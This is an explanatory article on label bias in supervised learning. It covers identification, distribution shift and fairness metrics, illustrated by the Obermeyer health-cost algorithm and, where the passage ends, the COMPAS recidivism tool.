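# Learning from biased labels: what can be recovered when selection or measurement depends on a sensitive attribute

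## How biased labels differ from distribution shift

Supervised machine learning fits a function to examples with recorded answers, called labels. A hospital that wants to predict diabetes, for example, fits a function that predicts past patients' diagnoses from their age, weight and symptoms. In medicine, policing and hiring, labels often differ from the facts, although textbooks usually treat the two as the same. A label exists only after a doctor has ordered a test, an officer has made an arrest or a manager has filled in a rating, and these people do not always treat every group alike. Label bias is a systematic difference between recorded and true labels that varies with a sensitive attribute such as race or sex.

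Machine learning has well-developed methods for distribution shift, a related problem in which a model is trained on one population and used on another. In both problems, the training data misrepresent the people the model will be used on. However, most methods for distribution shift assume that the training labels are correct, and this assumption fails when the labels are biased.

Some notation makes the difference exact. X stands for the features a model may use about a person, and A for the sensitive attribute. Y is the true label, equal to 1 if the person has the disease (or will reoffend, or would do the job well) and 0 otherwise. Ỹ is the recorded label, the one in the data file. S is a selection indicator, equal to 1 for people whose label somebody observed. The goal is the true function,

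q(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a),

the probability that the true label is 1 for a person with features x in group a. What an algorithm can estimate from a large file is the recorded function, r(x, a) = P(Ỹ = 1 | X = x, A = a). Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, set the problem up in this way and point out that the relation between the two functions is in general unknown.

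### Three ways a recording process can depend on the group

The simplest process flips labels. Let α be the flip rate for true negatives in a group (the probability that a 0 goes into the file as a 1) and β the flip rate for true positives. A person enters the file as positive either because she is positive and kept her label, or because she is negative and lost it, so

r(x, a) = (1 − β) q(x, a) + α (1 − q(x, a)) = α + (1 − α − β) q(x, a),

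with α and β depending on a. Brown and Dai (2020), in *Label Bias, Label Shift*, use a version that covers most earlier models. Taking 1 as the desirable outcome, they flip some negatives of the privileged group to positive and some positives of the disadvantaged group to negative. Earlier authors had set one of these rates to zero, or made the two equal.

A proxy label replaces the outcome with a different quantity. For example, a health-care algorithm may predict the cost of care instead of illness, even though less is spent on Black patients at the same level of illness. One can split the proxy into high and low values and treat mismatches with the outcome as label flips, but the flip rates will then usually vary with x as well as a, so two constants can no longer represent them in the formula above.

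Selective labels are correct where they exist, but they exist only for people with S = 1. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge released him. Selection turns into flipping when a database stores every missing label as a zero. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of learning from data with some confirmed positives and no confirmed negatives, gives medical records as a standard example. These records list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but rarely the ones a patient does not have, so an undiagnosed diabetic looks the same as a healthy person.

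Deleting A from the features does not remove any of this bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives how much of the bias an algorithm inherits when it perfectly predicts a biased label from some representation of a job or college application. The more the representation implicitly encodes group membership, the more of the bias the algorithm is likely to inherit. Predicting the recorded label more accurately does not prevent this, because the bias is part of what the algorithm predicts.

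### Two worlds, one data file

Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. One can show that a quantity is not identified by constructing two possible worlds that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data but differ in the value of that quantity. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the effect of a treatment in a whole population when the analyst sees only a selected part of it. The test works equally well for a classifier.

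In a hypothetical dataset, 200 of the 1,000 people in group B are labeled positive for an illness. One feature splits the group into a lower-risk half and a higher-risk half, with recorded rates of 10% and 30%. In world 1, the labels are correct. In world 2, 400 people are ill, and a clinic had a 50% chance of missing each of them.

| | Lower-risk half (500 people) | Higher-risk half (500 people) | Group B |
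|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded positive | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Truly positive, world 1 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Truly positive, world 2 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

In world 1, q equals r. In world 2, q equals 2r and β is one half, so the recorded rate is ½ · 2r = r. The distribution of features and recorded labels is therefore identical in both worlds. Given data with the same distribution, an algorithm returns functions with the same distribution, and no function it returns can be right in both worlds. Data from a million more people at the same clinic would only make the estimates of the 10% and 30% rates more precise. The construction requires only that r be at most one half at every x, because q = 2r is a probability. If some patients had a recorded rate of 70%, world 2 would require 140% of them to be ill, so the data would rule it out.

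That last remark is an example of partial identification, in which data narrow the range of a quantity without fixing its value. If the file contains no false positives and the clinic catches the same fraction c of true cases at every x, then q = r/c. Here c can lie anywhere from 0.3 (the highest recorded rate) to 1, so group B has between 200 and about 667 true positives. If that fraction can vary with x, the upper end rises to 1,000. If labels can instead flip in both directions at constant rates α and β, with α + β below 1, the range is about 111 to 667. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states the general rule for any number of classes. With two classes, a pair of flip rates fits the data whenever every recorded probability lies between α and 1 − β.

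Getting from a range to a single number requires a further assumption. Bekker and Davis list several that suffice when the file has no false positives and c is constant. One is that some recognisable group of people is always truly positive, so the recorded rate in that group equals c. A weaker one, irreducibility, is that the distribution of true negatives is not a mixture containing the distribution of positives. In the example, either assumption implies that everyone in the higher-risk half is ill, which gives 667 ill people in all. For flips in both directions, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, prove that exactly one solution satisfies both α + β < 1 (in an equivalent form) and irreducibility in both directions, and that this solution has the most label noise the data allow. Here, it would make everyone in the higher-risk half ill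 and everyone in the other half well, which gives 500. They also note that assuming no noise at all fits every data set; here that gives 200. If world 2 is the real one, all of these answers are wrong, and no one could tell from the file.

Outside information about how the labels became biased helps more than a more sophisticated method. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) models the biasing process as a small probabilistic program and takes the flip rates either from domain knowledge or from a subset of people who have both biased and unbiased labels. When the flip rates and the classifier must be learned together, several models minimise the loss equally well, and some of them may be biased. The paper does not address that case.

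Constant flipping preserves the order of people within a group. Since r rises with q, a model trained on recorded labels still ranks the members of group B who are more likely to be ill above those who are less likely, as Bekker and Davis observe. The order is not preserved across groups. If a clinic records another group correctly, a member of that group with a 40% chance of illness has a recorded rate of 40%, while a member of B in world 2 with a 60% chance has a recorded rate of 30%. The model will rank the first person above the second, even though the second is more likely to be ill.

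### Types of distribution shift

In the usual distribution shift setting, described for instance in *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), the analyst has labelled data from a source population and unlabelled features from a target population. The analyst assumes the source labels are correct and asks what changed between the two populations. The joint distribution can be factored as P(x) P(y | x) or as P(y) P(x | y), and these two factorizations give the standard types of shift.

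| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Target data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Distribution of features, P(x) | P(y given x) | Features only |
| Label shift | Frequency of outcomes, P(y) | P(x given y) | Features only |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x), in the pure case | Features and true labels |

Under covariate shift, the target clinic might have older patients than the source clinic, but a patient of a given age and symptoms is equally likely to be ill at either clinic. The remedy is to weight each training example by the ratio of target to source density at its features x. One can estimate this ratio from the features alone.

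Label shift suits cases in which the outcome causes the features. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, that in January suddenly flags 5%. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in either month; there is simply more of it. Because P(x | y) is unchanged, the detector's true and false positive rates are unchanged too, and the share of patients it flags satisfies

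share flagged = (true positive rate) × π + (false positive rate) × (1 − π),

where π is the new prevalence. If a detector flags 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, and now flags 26% of everybody, π must be 20%. The method needs every class to occur in the training data and a detector that flags the two classes at different rates. It does not need an accurate detector.

Concept shift, in which the relation between features and outcome changes, is harder to detect. It may occur because the classes are relative to some frame of reference, an example from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025). *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that if P(x) stays the same, no function of the features can reveal the change. In its tests, pure concept shift left all of its monitoring measures exactly unchanged. *When to Trust a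 PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm for models of tabular data that works without target labels and is good at catching harmful changes in the features. But its test counts a batch of data as normal whenever the features come from the same distribution as before, so under pure concept shift it should go off no more often than its false-alarm rate. An analyst therefore has to collect true labels after deployment, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes is slow and expensive.

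### Why held-out data do not expose label bias

Under all three types of shift, the training labels are correct for the training population. Held-out data from that population therefore shows how well a model does there, and fresh data from the target (with labels, in the case of concept shift) can expose the change. Neither is true under label bias. A held-out test set is a random part of the same file, so the same clinic missed the same kinds of people in it.

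Biased labels can inflate a rule's test score and also lead a developer to choose the wrong rule. Suppose she is choosing between two rules for group B, one that flags nobody and one that flags the whole higher-risk half. Measured against the recorded labels, flagging nobody is right for 800 of the 1,000 people and flagging the higher-risk half is right for 600. Measured against the true labels of world 2, flagging nobody is right for 600 and flagging the higher-risk half is right for 700. If she goes by test accuracy, she will choose to flag nobody, and a larger test set will make her more confident in that mistake.

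Blanchard and colleagues show which performance measures mislead in this way. When flip rates do not depend on the features, the best classifiers for recorded and true labels differ only in their cut-off, and the best cut-off for recorded labels is generally wrong for true ones. They cite one exception, balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on positives and on negatives. In the example, flagging the higher-risk half has the lower balanced error on both sets of labels, at 34% against 50% on the recorded labels and 29% against 50% on the true ones. The exception applies within each group, but not to the pooled data when flip rates differ between groups.

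Fresh data from the target population do not help either if the same institutions label them. A change in recorded labels is also ambiguous. If group B has 300 recorded positives next year, the disease may have spread, or the clinic may have begun to test more carefully. To model this ambiguity, Brown and Dai give each group a true base rate and a flip rate, and let either change between training and deployment. A change in the base rate is label shift. A change in the flip rate doesn't affect the true labels, but it alters the relation between features and recorded labels, so they class it technically as concept shift.

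The biased labels also undermine the correction for label shift described above. That correction estimates true and false positive rates from the training labels and assumes that each labelled class has the same distribution of features in both populations. When the file misses cases, its recorded negatives include both healthy people and undiagnosed patients, in proportions that change with the prevalence, so the assumption can fail for the recorded label Ỹ even if it holds for the true label Y.

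Brown and Dai then tested how much the combination matters. They trained logistic regression, alone and with several standard fairness corrections, on synthetic data and on the 1994 Adult census data. They flipped up to 25% of the eligible labels in the synthetic data and up to 40% in the census data, and shifted the base rates in the test set. Most combinations of algorithm and metric held up well, but two corrections had notable failures. Calibrated equalized odds learned quite different classifiers depending on whether the flips affected one group or both, though the amount of flipping mattered little. Reweighing could look unfair on biased test labels when it was fair on the true ones.

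The robustness deserves some caution because the scores of positives and negatives in the synthetic data centre three standard deviations apart. Most people are therefore easy to classify, and a moderate number of flips will hardly move the boundary. The models also trained only on data in which the groups' true base rates were equal, an assumption Brown and Dai say most work on label bias shares. By contrast, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that flipping the labels of a share of the disadvantaged group's positives in the training set hurt fairness markedly more than leaving members of that group out, and that the loss was mainly in that group's true positive rate. Leaving people out resembles covariate shift because both change who is in the data, while flipping labels changes what is recorded about them.

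Some researchers would object to separating biased labels from distribution shift. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) treats fairness, robustness and generalisation as views of one distributional problem. It finds that problems its theory declares equivalent differ by less than 3% in worst-group accuracy, so a remedy for one should work for another. This is useful where it applies, but worst-group accuracy measures agreement with the labels. If the worst-off group's labels are wrong, a method can score well and still reproduce the error.

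### Selection, where the two problems meet

Selective labels sit on the border, and a single assumption decides which side they fall on. Selection is ignorable when, among people with the same recorded features and group, being selected is unrelated to the true label:

P(Y = 1 | x, a, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | x, a).

If selection does not depend on the outcome once the features x and the sensitive attribute a are known, the problem is a covariate shift between the people with labels, who are the training population, and everybody, who are the target population. The features are distributed differently in the two populations, but the distribution of the outcome given the features is the same. Lipton and colleagues give "sample selection bias" as another name for covariate shift. An analyst can weight each labelled person by 1/P(S = 1 | x, a), provided that every kind of person had some chance of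 selection. According to Brown and Dai, earlier work by Kallus and Zhou used covariate-shift methods in this way to better estimate fairness metrics when prejudiced decisions had censored the training data.

When a doctor orders tests partly on the strength of something the file omits, a patient's pallor for instance, selection is not ignorable. Write s for the share of people at a given x and a whom the doctor tests, and m for the share of positives among them. Then

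q(x, a) = s · m + (1 − s) · P(Y = 1 | x, a, S = 0),

and the last probability concerns people nobody tested. It can be anything from 0 to 1. With 60% tested and 30% of those positive, q lies between 18% and 58%, and the data go no further. The outcome given the features now differs between the labelled people and the rest, as in concept shift, where the cure was to collect labels from the target. Here those are the missing labels. Nor can the analyst test ignorability in the file, since any value of the missing probability is compatible with it.

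Other assumptions can replace ignorability. Qiu and colleagues allow selection to depend on the outcome and still recover a treatment effect for the whole population. In one of their cases, they assume that the logarithms of the relevant densities are polynomials, so that the observed part determines the unobserved part. They also assume that no unrecorded factor influences both treatment and outcome. Their result extends what was known, but the analyst has to trust a curve in a region with no observations. Whether that is easier to believe than ignorability depends on the case.

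### Three fairness criteria and the labels they need

Researchers mostly use three criteria to judge whether a classifier treats groups alike. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) counts them among the foundations of the field. Ŷ denotes the prediction.

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group. Equal shares of each group receive a positive prediction.
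- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group. These are the true positive rates.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity, and in addition P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) is the same for every group, so false positive rates are equal as well.

Demographic parity doesn't use the label, so an auditor can check it on any file. Equal opportunity and equalized odds use Y, and an auditor who has only Ỹ will use Ỹ instead. How much this matters depends on which labels were flipped. In world 2, the rule that flags the higher-risk half catches 300 of 400 true positives and 150 of 200 recorded ones, which is 75% either way, because the clinic missed cases at random. Its false positive rate is 33% on the true labels and 44% on the recorded ones. An audit of equal opportunity would therefore be correct, but an audit of equalized odds could be wrong. If the clinic mostly misses mild cases,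 the measured true positive rate is wrong too, because the recorded positives are then the obvious ones that any model finds easily.

### Construct space and observed space

Whether to believe the recorded labels depends partly on facts about the world and partly on values. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) introduced the standard vocabulary for this question in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. The construct space represents people as they really are with respect to the task, for instance by a college applicant's grit or ability. The observed space represents them by what was measured, such as a survey score or a grade average. An observation process maps the construct space to the observed space, and a decision rule maps the observed space to decisions. Friedler and colleagues use the term structural bias for cases where the observation process distorts the distances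 between groups more than the distances within them.

We cannot observe the construct space, so any guarantee about it needs an axiom. One axiom, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between any two people differs by at most a small amount between the construct space and the observed space. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) restates the first as the view that differences in the recorded label reflect differences in the true label, and the second as the view that the true label is independent of the group. These two views contradict each other once the recorded labels show discrimination between groups.

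Each axiom supports a different kind of rule. Under "what you see is what you get", a rule that gives similar decisions to people with similar records also gives similar decisions to people who really are similar (at least when decisions vary by degrees, since a yes-or-no cut-off always separates some nearly identical pair). Under "we're all equal", a rule that gives all groups the same distribution of decisions, as demographic parity requires, is free of discrimination regardless of the observation process. Neither guarantee holds under the other axiom. If groups really differ, giving them the same distribution of decisions disadvantages the group that does better at the task. If the records exaggerate a difference between groups, treating similar records alike reproduces that exaggeration in the decisions.

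In the example, the choice of axiom determines which of the two worlds we infer. Suppose the file correctly shows 400 positives in another group of 1,000 people. Someone who trusts the record concludes that group B has 200 positives, while someone who assumes the groups are alike concludes that it has 400 and that the clinic missed half of them. If the clinic misses cases at the same rate at every x, the assumption that the groups are alike also identifies q as 2r.

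Trusting the record is reasonable where measurement is good and uniform, such as when everyone took the same laboratory test, and it spares the analyst from guessing at hidden quantities. The assumption is weak where there is evidence that the instrument is faulty. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, function differently for African-American students. Assuming that groups are equal is a sensible starting point for innate ability but a poor one for breast cancer in women and men, where it would treat correct records as errors. Equality can also be read as a moral claim that, even if the groups differ today, a decision-maker ought not to hold the difference against people who had no control over its causes. Because that claim is moral rather than factual, no data could refute it, and it gives no estimate of how many people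 in group B are ill.

Both axioms may be false. Friedler and colleagues allow that structural bias can act on top of real differences between groups. If 300 members of group B are ill and the clinic misses a third of them, the file again shows 200, and both axioms give the wrong number.

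## Medical cost as a label for illness

The clinic in the earlier example kept a single record of who was ill, and no analysis of that record could reveal the cases it missed. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a real algorithm using records of both what patients cost and how ill they were. US health systems and insurers use commercial software to pick patients for care-management programmes, in which nurses and primary care doctors give extra attention to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, so health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most. The algorithm's developer also assumed that the sickest patients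 will cost the most, and Obermeyer and colleagues tested this second assumption.

The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but not race) to predict their total medical spending the following year. In the notation above, Y is illness and Ỹ is cost. The data cover 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, for a total of about 100,000 patient-years. The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the system referred them to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

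### A score that is right about cost and wrong about illness

A score R is calibrated across groups for some outcome if patients with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to:

E[outcome | R, Black] = E[outcome | R, white].

Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar medical costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who tested the model on held-out cost data would have found nothing wrong.

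Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Accurate cost predictions can produce this gap because the hospital's Black patients generated less spending at the same level of illness. Suppose that white patients' care costs $2,000 a year per condition, and that Black patients with the same conditions cost $1,800 less in total. An accurate prediction of $6,000 then corresponds to 3 conditions for white patients and 3.9 for Black patients. In general, if each further condition adds k dollars in both groups and the spending gap is d dollars, Black patients have d/k more conditions than white patients with the same predicted cost.

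Obermeyer and colleagues found that actual spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap falls to $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses, so roughly a third of it reflects which conditions people had. Raw averages don't show this gap because Black patients were considerably sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540 for white patients).

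The gap could arise because poorer patients lack transport or time off work, or because some Black patients distrust the health system or meet doctors who treat them differently. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) traces racial differences in spending mainly to socioeconomic status and access to insurance. Since everyone in the hospital's sample had insurance, lack of coverage cannot explain the gap there. The types of spending also differed, with Black patients having fewer specialist visits and planned operations, and more emergency care and dialysis.

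### How many patients the bias displaced

To show how many places on the programme the disparity affects, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated an algorithm without it. Shin (2024) reconstructs the steps from the published code in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The simulation ranks white patients above the threshold from healthiest to sickest, and Black patients below it from highest to lowest score. Whenever the next Black patient has more chronic conditions than the healthiest remaining white patient, they swap places. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raises the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

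That figure does not estimate the share a fair algorithm would select, because the simulation uses the conditions patients turned out to have, which can't be known beforehand. The simulation also moves only Black patients up, so a very sick white patient just below the threshold never displaces anybody. The paper's second experiment, which gives a much smaller number, is a better guide to what a different algorithm would do.

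### Changing the label

In that experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the sample, without race as an input. The models differed only in their label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. They looked at the top 3% of predicted risk in the remaining third of the sample.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
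|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but the differences in accuracy are small compared with the differences in who is selected. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share of the selected group. The group then captures about a quarter less of total costs but almost as much of the avoidable costs, which are the ones such a programme might prevent. Obermeyer and colleagues nonetheless call the developer's choice reasonable, since one aim of these programmes is to save money, and cost is well measured and easy to obtain.

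The researchers took the results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the developer then kept the model, features and training procedure and changed only the label, to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost. In this trial on the developer's data, the excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. They planned to build the improvement into a future version, but the paper does not report its release.

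### Responses since 2019

Soon after the paper appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the algorithm. They identified the product as Impact Pro and told the company to show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. In Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019), the company responded that the researchers had confirmed the model to be "highly predictive of cost". It added that the score is one of many elements in the decision, and that the most important is the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

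The first part of that answer is true, but nobody disputed the accuracy about cost. The second part can be tested, because Obermeyer and colleagues knew which patients the hospital had enrolled. Of those patients, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. The doctors' knowledge therefore corrected little of the bias, at least at this hospital.

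Shin lists later official responses, including Federal Trade Commission guidance in 2021, a California inquiry in 2022 and a Senate hearing in 2024. Other vendors looked at their own products. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its diagnosis-based risk models on a sample of people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

Obermeyer and colleagues released synthetic data that imitate the confidential records, so researchers have also kept returning to the original case. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and looked for errors among clusters of similar patients. The converted score is accurate on average, predicting 1.35 conditions where patients had 1.36. But it predicts 0.78 too few for the third of patient-years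 with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too many for the rest, who are healthier. Overall, it understates Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. Part of this gap arises because Black patients are more often in the sickest cluster (49% of their patient-years, against 33%), where the score is too low for both groups, but a gap between the groups remains within that cluster.

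Modenesi and colleagues also trained a model directly on chronic conditions, and its average error was at most a quarter of a condition in each of the five main clusters. This is encouraging, but they measured the error against recorded conditions, the same label the model had learned from. The cost model also did well when it was tested against its own label, cost.

### Are diagnoses a better measure?

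The correction was possible because a second measure of health existed. Cost records alone cannot show whether Black and white patients with the same predicted cost are equally ill, or whether the Black patients are sicker and receive less care. Diagnoses can distinguish these two cases if doctors diagnose both groups equally well. Switching the label from cost to diagnoses replaces one assumption about measurement with another, which also needs checking.

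*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) provides evidence against this. It compares the electronic records of 134,513 participants in All of Us, a large US research programme, with what they said about their health. Participants who had delayed care or worried about affording it were more likely to be Black, and for 29 of 37 conditions they reported an illness missing from their records more often than other participants did. If that pattern held at the hospital, the true gap in illness was wider than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would still understate Black patients' needs.

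The error can also go in the opposite direction. *Risk factors of undiagnosed and uncontrolled hypertension in primary care patients* (2024) finds lower odds of undiagnosed high blood pressure among Black patients than among similar white patients, wherever the difference is statistically significant. Its subjects were already seeing a primary care doctor, as were the patients in the hospital's data.

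If doctors record a share c of a group's real conditions and make no false diagnoses, the recorded count is c times the true count. The gap at the 97th percentile would then disappear in the true counts only if c were 4.8/3.8, or 1.26, times as high for Black patients as for white patients. That is impossible if doctors record more than 79% of white patients' conditions. In the blood pressure study, doctors had missed 28% of cases among white women, and the odds ratio for a missed case in Black women was 0.61. These figures imply that doctors catch about 81% of cases in Black women and 72% in comparable white women, a ratio of 1.12. An imbalance of that size in every disease would shrink the gap by about half.

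Clinical measurements support the same conclusion. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at equal scores, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, 0.6 percentage points higher. These values do not depend on whether a doctor recorded a diagnosis, although they exist only for patients who were tested. The direction of the bias is therefore well supported, but its exact size, and therefore the true function q, depends on recording rates that cannot be determined from the hospital's data.

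### What a proxy can show about fairness

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out general conditions under which results for a proxy label also hold for the true outcome. Their fairness criterion is sufficiency, the comparison used above, which requires that the outcome be unrelated to group membership among people with the same score. A proxy can be downstream of the true outcome, meaning an effect of it, as a diagnosis is of illness, or upstream, meaning a cause of it, as high blood pressure is of stroke.

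| Position of the proxy | Unbiased if | Conclusion that always follows | Conclusion that needs further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream | Among people with the same true outcome, the proxy is unrelated to group | A score that fails on the proxy fails on the true outcome | A score that passes on the proxy passes on the true outcome |
| Upstream | Among people with the same proxy value, the true outcome is unrelated to group | A score that passes on the proxy passes on the true outcome | A score that fails on the proxy fails on the true outcome |

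Cost is a biased downstream proxy for illness, since equally ill patients cost different amounts depending on race. If diagnoses are an unbiased proxy, the first row supports what Obermeyer and colleagues concluded, because a score that fails on diagnosed conditions also fails on illness. The row gives less support to the replacement score, which might pass on diagnoses but still fail on illness, because noise in a proxy can hide a real difference. Mhasawade and colleagues saw some of this effect in a simulation with two unbiased proxies, where a model's unfairness looked smaller on the noisier one.

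A biased proxy supports much weaker conclusions. Under further assumptions, a score that passes a fairness test on the proxy must fail that test on the true outcome, but a score that fails on the proxy may be fair or unfair on the true outcome.

The criteria have two limits in practice. First, an analyst needs at least one unbiased proxy to detect a biased one, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open what to do when none is available. In their analysis of the synthetic hospital data, they take chronic conditions to be unbiased because the original study used them that way. Second, the table is based on the assumption that the features affect a downstream proxy only through the true outcome. Insurance claims include insurance type and past use of care, which plausibly affect whether a doctor records an illness. If they do, even the conclusion in the first row is no longer guaranteed.

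### When including race helps, and when it hurts

An analyst with only cost data might try to improve the algorithm by giving it the patient's race. Mhasawade and colleagues did this with a linear model of spending. Without race, white patients at the 55th percentile cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race made costs at that percentile equal, so the model was fairer as measured by cost, the only label available, but the gap in chronic conditions grew.

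Yet the same step can help. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. One feature, family history of the disease, was poorly measured. A smaller share of Black than white participants reported a known family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and a larger share did not know (7.2% against 4.4%), although Black participants were slightly more likely to develop the disease. A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among white participants but made almost no difference among Black participants (0.98 times).

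A model without race estimates a single effect of family history for everyone, in this case 1.26. It also treated the absence of a recorded family history as equal evidence of lower risk in both groups. As a result, it understated Black participants' risk and overstated white participants' risk. Adding race, and letting the effect of family history differ by race, improved calibration for both groups. Black participants then made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%, which could give more of them access to screening.

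The model's ability to rank Black participants by risk barely changed. The probability that it ranks a random person who developed cancer above one who did not rose from 0.608 to 0.611. Most of the change came from a general upward shift. Black participants without a known family history had 1.38 times the odds of comparable white participants. Poor recording of family history explains only a little of that difference. If one in ten of these Black participants really had a family history, and it affected their risk as much as it does for white participants, the group's odds would be about 7% higher, not 38%. Zink and colleagues name unequal screening, access to care and environment as other likely causes. Race was therefore a proxy for several factors missing from the model, as well as for unreliably recorded family history.

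In both cases, a model that includes race estimates the recorded function r(x, a). In the cancer study, the recorded outcome is close to the true one, so r is close to q, the true risk of a person with those recorded features in that group. This holds even if the features are flawed, because the model learns how they relate to the outcome in each group. When the label is cost, r(x, a) is expected spending, and a more accurate estimate of it includes the lower spending on Black patients.

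Suppose a Black patient and a white patient are equally ill and have identical features apart from race, and that such patients cost an average of $4,200 if Black and $6,000 if white. A model with race predicts those amounts and ranks the Black patient lower. A model without race predicts the same weighted average for both, $5,784 if 12% of such patients are Black, and ranks them equally. Zink and colleagues themselves warn that race adjustment may not help when the label is biased, citing the cost algorithm and a later analysis by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel of when leaving features out is better.

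KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions are moving away from race-based tools, so the distinction has practical consequences. Removing race can hide real risk when a tool predicts a well-recorded outcome. If the tool predicts cost, removing race prevents the model from applying the spending gap directly, but the gap remains in the cost data. The commercial algorithm never used race, yet it could still learn from each patient's past costs, which were lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients.

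## Arrest as a label for reoffending: COMPAS

Obermeyer and colleagues could check cost against diagnoses and blood tests. Researchers who study reoffending rarely have such a second measure, because a crime that the police never trace to anyone does not appear on the offender's record. They use arrest as a proxy for reoffending. In the notation above, Y is 1 if a person commits a new offence within a set period, and Ỹ is 1 if the police arrest that person for one.

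The best-known case is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) tested the tool for racial bias by comparing the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 with their later criminal records. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

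Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had given a high rating to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants (the false positive rates). Among those with a new arrest, it had given a low rating to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants (the false negative rates). ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, is now called equivant. Its *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of bias and appeals to a different criterion, predictive parity. A tool satisfies predictive parity if the people it rates high risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. In ProPublica's own figures, this rate, called the positive predictive value, was fairly close between the two groups, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

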